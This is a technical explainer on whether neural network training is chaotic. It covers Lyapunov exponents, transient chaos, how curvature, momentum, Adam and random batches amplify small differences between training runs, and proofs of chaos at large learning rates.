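# Is neural network training chaotic? Measuring how nearby training trajectories diverge

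## What it means for training to be chaotic

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Training usually starts from random weights and applies the same kind of small correction thousands or millions of times. This makes it a dynamical system, the mathematical term for a system that changes over time according to a rule. Some dynamical systems are chaotic, which means that two copies that start almost identically soon behave quite differently. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this when he restarted a weather model from slightly rounded numbers and could not reproduce his earlier run.

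Two runs of the same training setup can differ in small ways, such as the order of the data or how the hardware rounds a sum. Training may shrink these differences, so that a repeated run produces nearly the same model. If it magnifies them instead, the second model may do as well on average but answer many individual questions differently.

### Training as a repeated map

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network, written as one long list. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does its task on the training data. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, steps the opposite way:

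$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The right-hand side is a function, called the update map, that takes the current weights and returns the next ones. A training run applies this map repeatedly to its own output, and the resulting sequence of weights is the training trajectory. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, studied a network with only 83 weights that sorts iris flowers into three species. Its trajectory is a path through an 83-dimensional space. For a large language model, the space has billions of dimensions.

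Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of compute, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD follows the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes SGD as a random dynamical system, in which each possible batch has its own map and each step applies one of these maps at random.

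Many optimizers also have a memory. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so two runs with identical weights can still take different next steps. For this reason Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, define the training state as $x_t = (\theta_t, m_t, v_t)$, the weights together with both averages, and write the whole process as

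$$x_{t+1} = T_t(x_t)$$

The subscript on $T$ is there because the map changes with each batch and each adjustment of the learning rate.

When two runs of gradient descent have slightly different weights, the difference between their gradients determines whether they move together or apart. If the weights differ by a tiny $\delta$, the gradients differ by $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature in every direction. After one step, the difference between the runs becomes $(I - \eta H)\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

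### The textbook definition

Skokos (2008), in *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation*, adopts a well-known definition of chaos due to the mathematician Robert Devaney. A map from a set to itself is chaotic if it meets three conditions:

- Sensitivity to initial conditions. There is some fixed distance such that, however close one looks to any starting point, one finds another whose path eventually gets further away than that distance.
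- Topological transitivity. Paths lead from any small region to any other, so the system does not fall into separate compartments.
- Dense periodic points. Arbitrarily close to every point lies one whose path repeats itself exactly.

Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, add that a rigorous definition would also require a bounded set. A single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ shows why. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h = 3$, the weight flips sign and doubles in size at every step, and the gap between any two runs doubles too. The runs separate exponentially, but only because they grow without bound, and their positions are easy to predict.

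Studies of real networks seldom test every property that defines chaos. Herrmann and colleagues say they use "chaotic" to mean sensitivity alone, because sensitivity determines whether a small change in the weights still leads to a similar solution. Skokos reports the same usage across physics and the applied sciences. Most of the evidence about training therefore concerns sensitivity, and a claim that training "is chaotic" usually means only that it is sensitive to small changes.

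### Measuring the rate of separation

Sensitivity concerns how far nearby paths get from each other. The Lyapunov exponent gives the rate. If $\delta_0$ is a vanishingly small initial difference and $\delta_t$ is what the dynamics have made of it after time $t$, the exponent is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

where the double bars denote the size of the difference. A positive exponent means that differences grow exponentially on average, and a negative one that they shrink. At zero they may still grow, but more slowly than any exponential. In principle each direction of the initial difference could have its own exponent, though Skokos explains that a randomly chosen direction yields the largest one with probability one.

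Nobody can run a computer for ever, so in practice researchers measure a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the same average over a window of length $T$:

$$\lambda_T = \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\|\delta_T\|}{\|\delta_0\|}$$

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) reports a divergence rate of 0.68 per epoch in a small image classifier trained at an unusually large learning rate. At that rate, the difference between two runs nearly doubles each epoch ($e^{0.68} \approx 1.97$). A difference in the eighth decimal place grows by a factor of $10^8$, enough to reach the first digit, in $\ln(10^8)/0.68 \approx 27$ epochs. Starting the runs a thousand times closer together delays this by only about ten epochs.

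Growth like this has to stop once the copies are as far apart as the region they move in allows. In that classifier, it stopped after roughly 30 epochs. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reduces each trajectory to one number per epoch and can still recover the time at which the separation levels off.

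Because the growth saturates, the experimenter has to choose a window in which to fit the exponent. Danovski and colleagues estimate the exponent by training slightly perturbed copies of a network. They choose the window by looking at the curve, or by trying several windows and keeping those with the best exponential fit. This is reasonable, but it makes the growth more likely to look exponential.

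A positive finite-time exponent also doesn't prove exponential growth. If a distance grows in proportion to time, increasing a hundredfold over 100 steps, the formula gives $\ln(100)/100 \approx 0.046$ per step, which looks like weak chaos. Over 10,000 steps the same process gives 0.0009. Skokos treats this decrease towards zero as the sign of regular motion, whereas in chaotic motion the value settles at a positive constant. Telling the two apart takes many steps, and weaker chaos requires more.

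### Why training fits the definition badly

A training run produces only a finite series of steps, because it stops when the budget runs out or the model is good enough. The separation of interest between nearby trajectories may occur during only a small part of the run.

Training for longer would not make the definition fit, because a run that converges has no positive exponent in the limit. Suppose early training magnifies a difference by $10^8$ and later training leaves it unchanged. The average rate after $t$ epochs is then $18.4/t$, which is 0.68 at epoch 27, 0.018 at epoch 1,000, and zero in the limit. Something close to this should happen near the end of a successful run. Chemnitz and colleagues analyse networks with more weights than they need to fit their data, whose best solutions form a continuous surface instead of isolated points. The loss is flat along that surface, so the update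 map neither stretches nor shrinks a difference, and the exponent in those directions is exactly zero. In the directions that lead off the surface, differences between nearby runs shrink if the solution is stable. By the strict definition such a run is not chaotic, however much its first epochs magnified small differences. The argument fails only for a run that never settles, which can happen at high learning rates.

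Devaney's definition also assumes that a single map is applied forever. A periodic point must return to itself under that map, but in ordinary training the map changes from step to step. Danovski and colleagues keep the map fixed by computing the gradient on the full dataset at a constant learning rate, but no one trains large models this way. When batches vary, Chemnitz and colleagues can still define a Lyapunov exponent using products of random matrices, as long as the learning rate is constant and every batch is drawn at random in the same way. That definition no longer applies when a schedule raises the learning rate and later lowers it, because late steps then follow different statistics from early ones. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate sensitivity separately at a series of checkpoints (saved states of the run) instead of computing one number for the whole run.

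The answer also depends on how distance is measured. Skokos shows that this choice doesn't matter in the infinite-time limit, because any two ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers differ by at most a constant factor. Over a short window, that factor can affect the exponent. For example, we can measure the difference between two networks by summing the absolute differences in all $N$ weights or by taking the ordinary straight-line distance. The sum is between 1 and $\sqrt{N}$ times the straight-line distance. For 50,000 weights, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 224, so switching measures can change a 27-epoch exponent by up to $\ln(224)/27 \approx 0.2$ per epoch, nearly a third of 0.68.

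Including the optimizer's memory in the distance between two training runs creates a problem of units. Multiplying the loss by a constant $c$ multiplies AdamW's average gradient by $c$ and its average squared gradient by $c^2$, but the direction of the step stays practically the same. A distance that combined these numbers without rescaling them would change even though nothing important about the training had changed. Liu and colleagues use relative changes instead.

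Whether two runs have diverged also depends on how the distance between them is measured, and comparing weights may be the wrong way to measure it. Reordering the neurons within a layer can move a network far in weight space without changing its outputs. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares trained networks by the straight-line distance between their weights, the similarity of their internal activations, and the loss barrier between them. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two networks exceeds the loss interpolated between its ends, and the paper computes it both before and after matching up the neurons. Weight distance and loss barriers were correlated in some of the paper's settings but not in general.

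### Transient chaos and sensitive outcomes

Physicists faced a similar mismatch with dice, pinball and other systems that always come to rest. In *Doubly Transient Chaos*, Motter, Gruiz and colleagues (2013) studied a magnetic pendulum, an iron bob swinging above three magnets. Friction eventually stops the bob at one of three resting points, but two trajectories that start from almost the same spot can separate exponentially for a while and end at different magnets. The finite-time exponents are positive even though the system has no permanent chaotic motion.

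In transient chaos, nearby trajectories separate exponentially for a time before the system settles. This describes training much better than the textbook notion of chaos does. Gradient descent at a small learning rate lowers the loss at each step, much as friction lowers the pendulum's energy. Jiménez-González and colleagues apply the term to the first few dozen epochs of their runs, when the learning rate is large enough for nearby copies to separate but the network still learns. The comparison with the pendulum is imperfect because fresh batches keep pushing the network's weights, while the pendulum receives no outside push after its release.

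Someone who wants a particular model cares less about the rate of separation than about where the run ends. Sensitivity of the final state captures this. Physicists call the set of starting points that lead to one resting state its basin of attraction, and the outcome is uncertain near the boundary between two of them. If one knows the starting point only to within $\varepsilon$, the share of starting points with an uncertain outcome behaves like

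$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\alpha}$$

A smooth boundary has $\alpha = 1$, so increasing the precision tenfold reduces the uncertainty by 90%. A finely folded boundary has a smaller $\alpha$, and at $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the uncertainty requires about a thousand times the precision.

*Slim Fractals* (Chen, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) shows how fine the folding can get by simulating a ball on a stationary roulette with three slots. On one shape of surface, each magnification of a boundary between starting points that lead to different slots revealed new strips leading to another slot, down to the limit of the simulation's arithmetic at about $10^{-31}$. On another shape, the boundary was simple, but only below about $10^{-15}$. In practice the ball's final slot is equally unpredictable on both surfaces, and training arithmetic usually rounds far more coarsely than either scale.

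A neural network's best solutions can form a continuous surface, so two training runs may stop at different weights that amount to the same model. Researchers therefore need a criterion for when two outcomes differ. The usual one is the loss barrier, a rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights, though one can also compare the networks' predictions. Two networks with no barrier between them are said to share a "basin", meaning a region of weights joined by straight lines of low loss, which is distinct from a "basin of attraction". Either criterion can be used when training is finite and the update rule changes from step to step. Researchers can copy a network partway through training, slightly change the weights of one copy, train both to the end and compare them.

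### Noise, loss blow-up and depth

Runs can separate without any chaos. Suppose a number is halved at every step and then has a random amount added to it. Two copies that receive the same random amounts draw together, because the gap between them halves each time. If they receive different amounts, new differences keep them apart even though the halving shrinks each one. In ordinary training, the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds receive new differences at every step. Even runs with identical code, data and seed can differ through nondeterminism, when the hardware performs floating-point operations in another order and rounds differently.

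To isolate chaos, an experiment must hold the noise fixed. Kwok and colleagues copy a partly trained network, perturb one copy once, and then train both with the same batches and the same random choices. Any further separation must come from the training map. Liu and colleagues also replay identical batches, and analyse changes of batch order separately because a new order alters the map. Rounding errors are an intermediate case because they enter repeatedly, as noise does, but are so small that only amplification could turn them into a visibly different model.

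Here, "divergence" means the growth of the distance between two runs. Engineers often use the same word for a single run whose loss explodes, which is better called loss blow-up. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) defines a run as diverged, in this second sense, if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and a token is a word or piece of a word.) Two runs can end as different models while both loss curves fall smoothly, so a smooth curve is no evidence that the runs stayed close. The two kinds of divergence can also occur together. Of four runs in that study that differed only in their seed, two blew up and two did not.

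A third confusion is about what counts as time. One can follow a small change in the weights from one training step to the next, or a small change in an input, such as a few altered pixels, from one layer of the network to the next. Both can be measured with Lyapunov exponents, and both have an "edge of chaos", the boundary between settings in which small differences shrink and settings in which they grow. Chemnitz and colleagues call the first dynamics of the network, because the weights change, and the second dynamics on the network, because a signal passes through fixed weights. The two kinds of sensitivity can change in opposite directions during training. Herrmann and colleagues found that sensitivity to small changes in the weights falls as training goes on, and they cite earlier work in which sensitivity to the input rises.

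## How curvature and the optimizer stretch a small difference

One step of gradient descent turns a tiny difference $\delta$ between two copies of a network into $(I - \eta H)\,\delta$. The Hessian changes as the weights move, so the rule for a whole run, the tangent equation, uses a new Hessian $H_t$ at each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

In general a matrix both turns and stretches a difference. The Hessian, however, has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches. Along each of them it acts as a single number $h$, the curvature of the loss in that direction, and one step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta h$. The difference grows when this factor is larger than 1 or smaller than $-1$, which happens in two cases:

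$$h < 0 \quad \text{or} \quad h > \frac{2}{\eta}$$

Herrmann and colleagues prove this condition for SGD without momentum. They call $\ln|1 - \eta h|$ a local Lyapunov exponent, meaning a finite-time exponent over a single step, and describe a direction as locally chaotic when its exponent is positive.

At a learning rate of 0.1, the upper threshold is 20. A direction with curvature $-1$ has a factor of 1.1, so a difference along it doubles in a little over seven steps. With curvature 5, the factor is 0.5 and the difference halves at every step. With curvature 21, the factor is $-1.1$, so the difference grows as fast as it does with curvature $-1$ but changes sign at every step.

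The difference grows at curvatures $-1$ and 21 for different reasons. Where curvature is negative, the loss bends downwards like the crest of a ridge, and two copies on opposite sides slide away from each other. Where curvature is very high, the loss forms a narrow valley, and each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side. A smaller learning rate prevents only the overshooting. At 0.05, the factor for curvature 21 is $-0.05$, which nearly erases the difference in one step. The factor for curvature $-1$ is 1.05, so two of the shorter steps increase the difference about as much as one longer step did. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis, which treated training as continuous in time, found only the growth from negative curvature, because overshooting requires steps of finite size.

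### Many steps in a row

Over a whole run, the tangent equation multiplies the initial difference by a product of matrices, one per step. If every curvature stays between 0 and $2/\eta$, none of these matrices can lengthen a difference, so two nearby runs of gradient descent cannot move farther apart.

Negative curvature at every step does not guarantee that two runs keep separating. Suppose a network has two weights, and at a learning rate of 0.1 their curvatures are $-1$ and 5 on odd steps and 5 and $-1$ on even steps. Every step then has a locally chaotic direction, with a local exponent of 0.095. But each weight's difference is multiplied by 1.1 on one step and by 0.5 on the next, so it shrinks to 0.55 of its size every two steps. Negative curvature separates two runs for long only if their difference keeps pointing in a direction of negative curvature. Counting negative eigenvalues at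 each step therefore cannot establish sustained divergence, which requires following an actual difference through the product of the per-step Jacobians.

### Momentum

Most optimizers carry some of their previous movement into the next step. Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the last step to the current one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t) + \beta(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

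The next difference now depends on the last two. Along a direction of constant curvature $h$,

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 + \beta - \eta h)\,\delta_t - \beta\,\delta_{t-1}$$

To find the growth rate, suppose that each step multiplies the difference by the same number $r$. Substituting $\delta_t = r^t$ gives a quadratic equation:

$$r^2 - (1 + \beta - \eta h)\,r + \beta = 0$$

The equation has two solutions, and the one larger in magnitude determines the long-run growth. The upper threshold is $h = (2 + 2\beta)/\eta$, the curvature at which $r = -1$ becomes a solution. With a learning rate of 0.1, increasing $\beta$ from 0 to the common choice of 0.9 raises this threshold from 20 to 38. The lower threshold stays at zero.

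| Curvature $h$ | Size of factor per step, no momentum | Size of factor per step, momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 39 | 2.90 | 1.32 |

Momentum thus stops a difference from growing at curvature 21 but makes it grow faster at curvature $-1$. Over 50 steps in the direction with curvature $-1$, plain gradient descent magnifies a difference by a factor of 117, and gradient descent with momentum by a factor of more than 900,000. Momentum also makes differences shrink more slowly at curvature 5, so old differences last longer.

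Much of the extra growth comes from longer steps. Momentum adds up past gradients, so with a coefficient of 0.9 and a steady gradient, each step grows to ten times its length without momentum. Some optimizers avoid this by averaging past gradients instead, which is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1 - \beta$. At the same nominal learning rate of 0.1, the upper threshold is then 380, and the factor at curvature $-1$ is only 1.065, less than without momentum. A claim that momentum makes training more or less sensitive is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the learning rate was adjusted.

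The threshold also depends on the type of momentum. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives it as $(2 + 2\beta)/(\eta(1 + 2\beta))$ for Nesterov momentum, a variant that applies the momentum correction once more within each step. In the example this is about 13.6, lower than the 20 for plain gradient descent.

Momentum also turns differences in speed into differences in position. Suppose two copies have the same weights but their last steps differed by $u$. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, on a flat stretch of the loss their later steps differ by $0.9u$, $0.81u$ and so on, and their weights end up $9u$ apart. The gap then stops growing, so there is no positive exponent, but a researcher who measured only the first few dozen steps could mistake this growth for the start of exponential separation.

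### Adam

For each weight, Adam divides its running average of the gradient ($m$) by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient ($v$). Weights with small gradients therefore take steps about as large as weights with large ones. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With $g_t$ for the gradient and $\kappa$ for the strength of the weight decay, the update is

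$$\begin{aligned}
m_{t+1} &= m_t + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_t) \\
v_{t+1} &= v_t + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_t) \\
u_{t+1} &= \frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}} + \epsilon} \\
\theta_{t+1} &= (1 - \eta\kappa)\,\theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}
\end{aligned}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All products and divisions apply to each weight separately.

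A small difference between two copies now has three parts: $\delta^\theta$ in the weights, $\delta^m$ in the average gradient and $\delta^v$ in the average square. Liu and colleagues differentiate the update to find how these parts feed each other:

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta^m_{t+1} &= \beta_1 \delta^m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, H_t \delta^\theta_t \\
\delta^v_{t+1} &= \beta_2 \delta^v_t + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t \odot H_t \delta^\theta_t \\
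\delta^u_{t+1} &= \frac{\delta^{\hat m}_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}} + \epsilon} - \frac{\hat m_{t+1} \odot \delta^{\hat v}_{t+1}}{2\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}} + \epsilon)^2} \\
\delta^\theta_{t+1} &= (1 - \eta\kappa)\,\delta^\theta_t - \eta\, \delta^u_{t+1}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\odot$ denotes multiplication weight by weight. A difference in the weights changes the gradient through the Hessian, which changes both averages and therefore the next step. A difference can also start in the averages and reach the weights one step later. Without further differences in the gradient, a difference in $m$ would halve in about seven steps at $\beta_1 = 0.9$, and a difference in $v$ would halve in about 690 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

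Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ can amplify a difference even where the curvature is modest. Suppose two weights have typical gradients of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-6}$, and the average gradient of each changes by $10^{-7}$. The first weight's step changes by about $10^{-5}$ of the learning rate, while the second's changes by about a tenth of the learning rate, ten thousand times as much. Liu and colleagues conclude that this term can be large even while the loss curve is smooth, so an analysis of the weights alone misses part of Adam's sensitivity.

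Adam has no exact counterpart to the fixed threshold of gradient descent. Even on a perfectly quadratic loss its update is not linear, because $v$ depends on squared gradients. Cohen and colleagues therefore study "frozen Adam", in which $v$ keeps its current value. Dividing by a fixed $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$ gives each weight its own learning rate, and this is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with a rescaled version, the preconditioned Hessian:

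$$P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}, \qquad P = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$$

Frozen Adam becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the preconditioned sharpness, exceeds

$$\frac{2 + 2\beta_1}{\eta\,(1 - \beta_1)}$$

which is $38/\eta$ at $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Cohen and colleagues found that real Adam loses stability at about the same point, and in their full-batch runs the preconditioned sharpness settled near this value. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers the high threshold as one possible reason why Adam is such a forgiving optimizer, since momentum alone raises it by a factor of 19.

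The threshold on ordinary curvature moves as gradients change. At a learning rate of 0.001, a single weight with $\sqrt{v} = 0.01$ becomes unstable when its ordinary curvature passes 380, because its preconditioned curvature is 100 times larger. If its gradients then shrink tenfold and $v$ catches up, the limit falls to 38. A direction can therefore become unstable even if the shape of the loss doesn't change.

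The same dependence limits how far an instability can grow. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Fong and Yang prove for simple quadratic losses that overshooting enlarges the gradients, larger gradients raise $v$, and a larger $v$ lowers the preconditioned curvature again. They also construct a case in which the preconditioned sharpness stays above the threshold permanently while training remains stable. In that case, one weight is exactly at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, its $v$ decays, and its preconditioned curvature rises past the threshold.

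Fong and Yang use the example to argue that curvature along the gradient is a better guide to how a run behaves. But a run that looks stable can still separate from a copy displaced slightly along the neglected direction, which the original run never explores. The copy has a gradient in that direction and will oscillate along it with growing size until its own $v$ has risen enough to stop it.

Adam can also fail to settle while staying below the frozen threshold, so the frozen rule is an approximation. Fong and Yang find such runs, which repeat every four steps forever, when $\epsilon = 0$ and $\beta_2 \le \beta_1^2$. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this requires $\beta_2$ to be at most 0.81, well below the usual 0.999.

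### Random batches

In SGD every batch has its own Hessian. Two copies that receive the same batches therefore have their difference multiplied by a different matrix at each step, and after $n$ steps it is

$$\delta_n = (I - \eta H_{n})(I - \eta H_{n-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{1})\,\delta_0$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $i$. The order of the matrices matters, so averaging the Hessians does not give the growth rate.

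The theory is cleanest at a minimum where the network fits every training example exactly. There the gradient of each example is zero, so no batch moves the weights, and the product draws its matrices from the same fixed collection forever. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, define the Lyapunov exponent of SGD at such a minimum as

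$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \ln \big\| (I - \eta H_n) \cdots (I - \eta H_1) \big\|$$

They leave out the flat directions along the surface of minima, where every factor is exactly 1. Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem, a result from probability theory, guarantees that the random product has the same limit for almost every sequence of batches. Chemnitz and Engel then prove, under mild conditions, that SGD has a positive chance of settling near the minimum if $\lambda$ is negative, and does not settle there if $\lambda$ is positive, however close it starts. The proof covers networks with a single numerical output, trained on one example at a time, and Chemnitz and Engel explain that it extends to broader settings with minor changes.

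With only one direction, the exponent is a simple average. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that SGD is then drawn to the point exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln|1 - \eta h|\big] < 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over batches. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a batch has curvature 1 or 29 with equal probability. The mean curvature is 15, so full-batch gradient descent has a factor of $-0.5$ and is stable. SGD multiplies the difference by 0.9 on one kind of batch and by $-1.9$ on the other. A typical pair of steps multiplies its size by $0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71$, or about 1.31 per step, so the exponent is 0.27 and SGD is unstable.

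Instability can also come from many directions that are each harmless on the full dataset. Suppose each of 30 training examples constrains a separate direction with curvature 30. Averaged over the dataset, the curvature in each direction is 1, and gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks every difference by a factor of 0.9. But when SGD uses one example per step, the curvature in that example's direction is 30, and the step doubles the difference in that direction. This is why the sum of all curvatures, called the trace of the Hessian, matters for SGD. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that a minimum can be linearly stable for SGD, by their definition, only if the trace is at most $2/\eta$. For gradient descent, the same limit applies only to the largest curvature. In the example, the limit is 20, which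 the trace of 30 exceeds but the largest curvature of 1 does not.

Larger batches average out some of this variation. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the largest learning rate at which the average squared distance from a minimum stays bounded, and prove that reducing the batch size can never raise it. Training with batches of $B$ examples has the same threshold as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability of about $1/B$ and a full-batch step otherwise. If half the examples in a large dataset have curvature 1 and half have curvature 29, each step multiplies the average squared distance by $0.25 + 1.96/B$. This factor is 2.21 for single examples, 1.23 for batches of two and 0.90 for batches of three, so three examples are enough for stability in this case.

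With batches of two, the exponent is $-0.21$, so a typical difference shrinks by about a fifth at each step. The average squared distance still grows, because a few runs draw many batches of curvature 29 and move so far that they dominate the average. An experimenter who reports the mean separation over many pairs of runs may therefore find growth even though most pairs are converging.

Random batches can even hold SGD at a point that gradient descent would leave. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is $-6$ or 5 with equal probability. The mean curvature is $-0.5$, so full-batch differences grow by a factor of 1.05 per step. SGD instead multiplies the difference by 1.6 or 0.5 at random. The product of these two factors is 0.8, so a typical difference shrinks over many steps. Ziyin and colleagues show that this can happen at saddle points, where the loss curves down in some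 directions and up in others, provided that the batch noise vanishes at the saddle point. Two SGD runs will therefore not necessarily separate where the average curvature is negative.

These exponents describe SGD close to a single minimum, at a constant learning rate. Chemnitz and colleagues call this setting "a vast simplification" of real training and say that using the exponent beyond the neighbourhood of a minimum is far from trivial. For most of a run, the weights are still moving and the Hessians keep changing, so only a finite-time exponent measured along the actual path applies.

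### Repeated disturbances and large differences

The tangent equation also covers disturbances that arise throughout a run, such as rounding errors. Liu and colleagues write the final difference as a sum of these disturbances, each grown or shrunk by the steps that follow it. If every step multiplies differences by 1.1, a single initial error grows about 14,000 times in 100 steps. Adding a new error of the same size and direction at every step brings the total to about 138,000 times the size of one error, or ten times as much. If every step halves differences, the total never exceeds twice the size of one error. The final difference therefore depends far more on how the update map scales errors than on how many errors there are.

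All these calculations assume that the difference is small. The tangent equation ignores an error proportional to the square of the difference, which is negligible at first but grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. If the difference is too small, however, computers may round it away. Herrmann and colleagues met both limits in their small networks. The linear approximation failed for perturbations longer than 0.1, while shorter ones behaved more and more randomly, probably because of numerical error.

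A single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac14 w^4 - \tfrac12 w^2$ shows what happens when the difference becomes large. This loss has a crest at $w = 0$, with curvature $-1$, and a minimum on each side, at $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent follows the rule

$$w_{t+1} = 1.1\,w_t - 0.1\,w_t^3$$

Two copies start $10^{-8}$ apart, on opposite sides of the crest. Near zero the cubic term is negligible, and the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, as the tangent equation predicts. After 300 steps the copies are 2 apart because each has settled in its own minimum, whereas the tangent equation at the crest would put them about 26,000 apart. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so any further small difference is multiplied by 0.8 at each step.

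If both copies instead start near $w = 0.5$, again $10^{-8}$ apart, the difference grows at first because the curvature there is $-0.25$, but it disappears as both copies end at $w = 1$. Both pairs begin with a positive local exponent, but only the earlier pair ends as two different models. Even that pair's outcome is easy to predict, because the boundary between the two minima is a single point and the sign of the starting weight determines which minimum each copy reaches.

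## Proofs of chaos and fractal boundaries at large learning rates

At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on the double-well loss $\tfrac14 w^4 - \tfrac12 w^2$ settles in one of the two minima, $w = 1$ or $w = -1$. At larger learning rates the same loss produces chaos. For any learning rate, the update rule is

$$w_{t+1} = (1+\eta)\,w_t - \eta\,w_t^3$$

The curvature at each minimum is 2, so a step there multiplies a small difference by $1 - 2\eta$. Both minima lose stability at a learning rate of 1, where this factor reaches $-1$.

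Just above a learning rate of 1, the weight ends up alternating between two values on either side of a minimum rather than blowing up. At a learning rate of 1.1, the values are about 0.81 and 1.12. This two-step cycle becomes unstable at $\sqrt5 - 1 \approx 1.24$, where a four-step cycle replaces it, followed by an eight-step cycle and so on. Each doubling needs a smaller increase in the learning rate than the last, and infinitely many occur below about 1.30. This sequence, called period doubling, is a common route into chaos. Jiménez-González and colleagues plotted it for this loss and found positive Lyapunov exponents at learning rates beyond the doublings, except in windows where the weight settles into a short cycle again.

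At a learning rate of 2, the training trajectory can be solved exactly. Substituting $w = \sqrt2 \sin\varphi$ turns the update rule into $\varphi_{t+1} = 3\varphi_t$, so each step triples the angle. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ per step, and a difference of $10^{-8}$ between two trajectories grows to order 1 in about 17 steps. Above 2, the loss grows without bound from almost every starting point.

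Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, prove where these regimes begin and end. They study a cubic map that describes how the error changes from step to step. With $z = \eta(w^2 - 1)$, the double well gives exactly this map:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t^3 + (\eta - 2)\,z_t^2 + (1 - 2\eta)\,z_t$$

The same map also covers some two-layer networks that square their hidden signals, provided that the output layer is fixed and the training examples are orthogonal. For the double well, the theorem gives these ranges:

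| Learning rate | Behaviour from almost every start in the bounded range |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.83 | The error shrinks at every step |
| 0.83 to 1 | The error can rise on its way to zero |
| 1 to $a_*$ | The run stays bounded, with cycles but no Li-Yorke chaos |
| $a_*$ to 2 | The run stays bounded, and the map has Li-Yorke chaos |
| Above 2 | The loss blows up |

The proof shows that $a_*$ lies between 1 and 2 but does not give its value. Li-Yorke chaos requires cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starts whose trajectories keep coming arbitrarily close together and moving apart again. That set can be so small that a random start has zero probability of being in it. The theorem also shows that if the map has a stable cycle, almost every run converges to that cycle, even in the chaotic range, so Li-Yorke chaos alone does not make a typical run unpredictable.

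The double well is also a limited model of training. Above a learning rate of 1, almost no run reaches a minimum, so persistent chaos and successful training never occur together.

### Chaos from fine ripples

A learning rate can be small for the overall shape of a loss and still far too large for its details. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, study losses made of a smooth part and fine ripples, such as

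$$f(x) = \tfrac14 x^4 + \epsilon \sin(x/\epsilon)$$

For small $\epsilon$ the ripples are very shallow, but their slopes are as large as 1 and their curvature is as large as $1/\epsilon$. A step much longer than a ripple lands at an arbitrary point on another ripple, where the slope acts like a random push on the next step.

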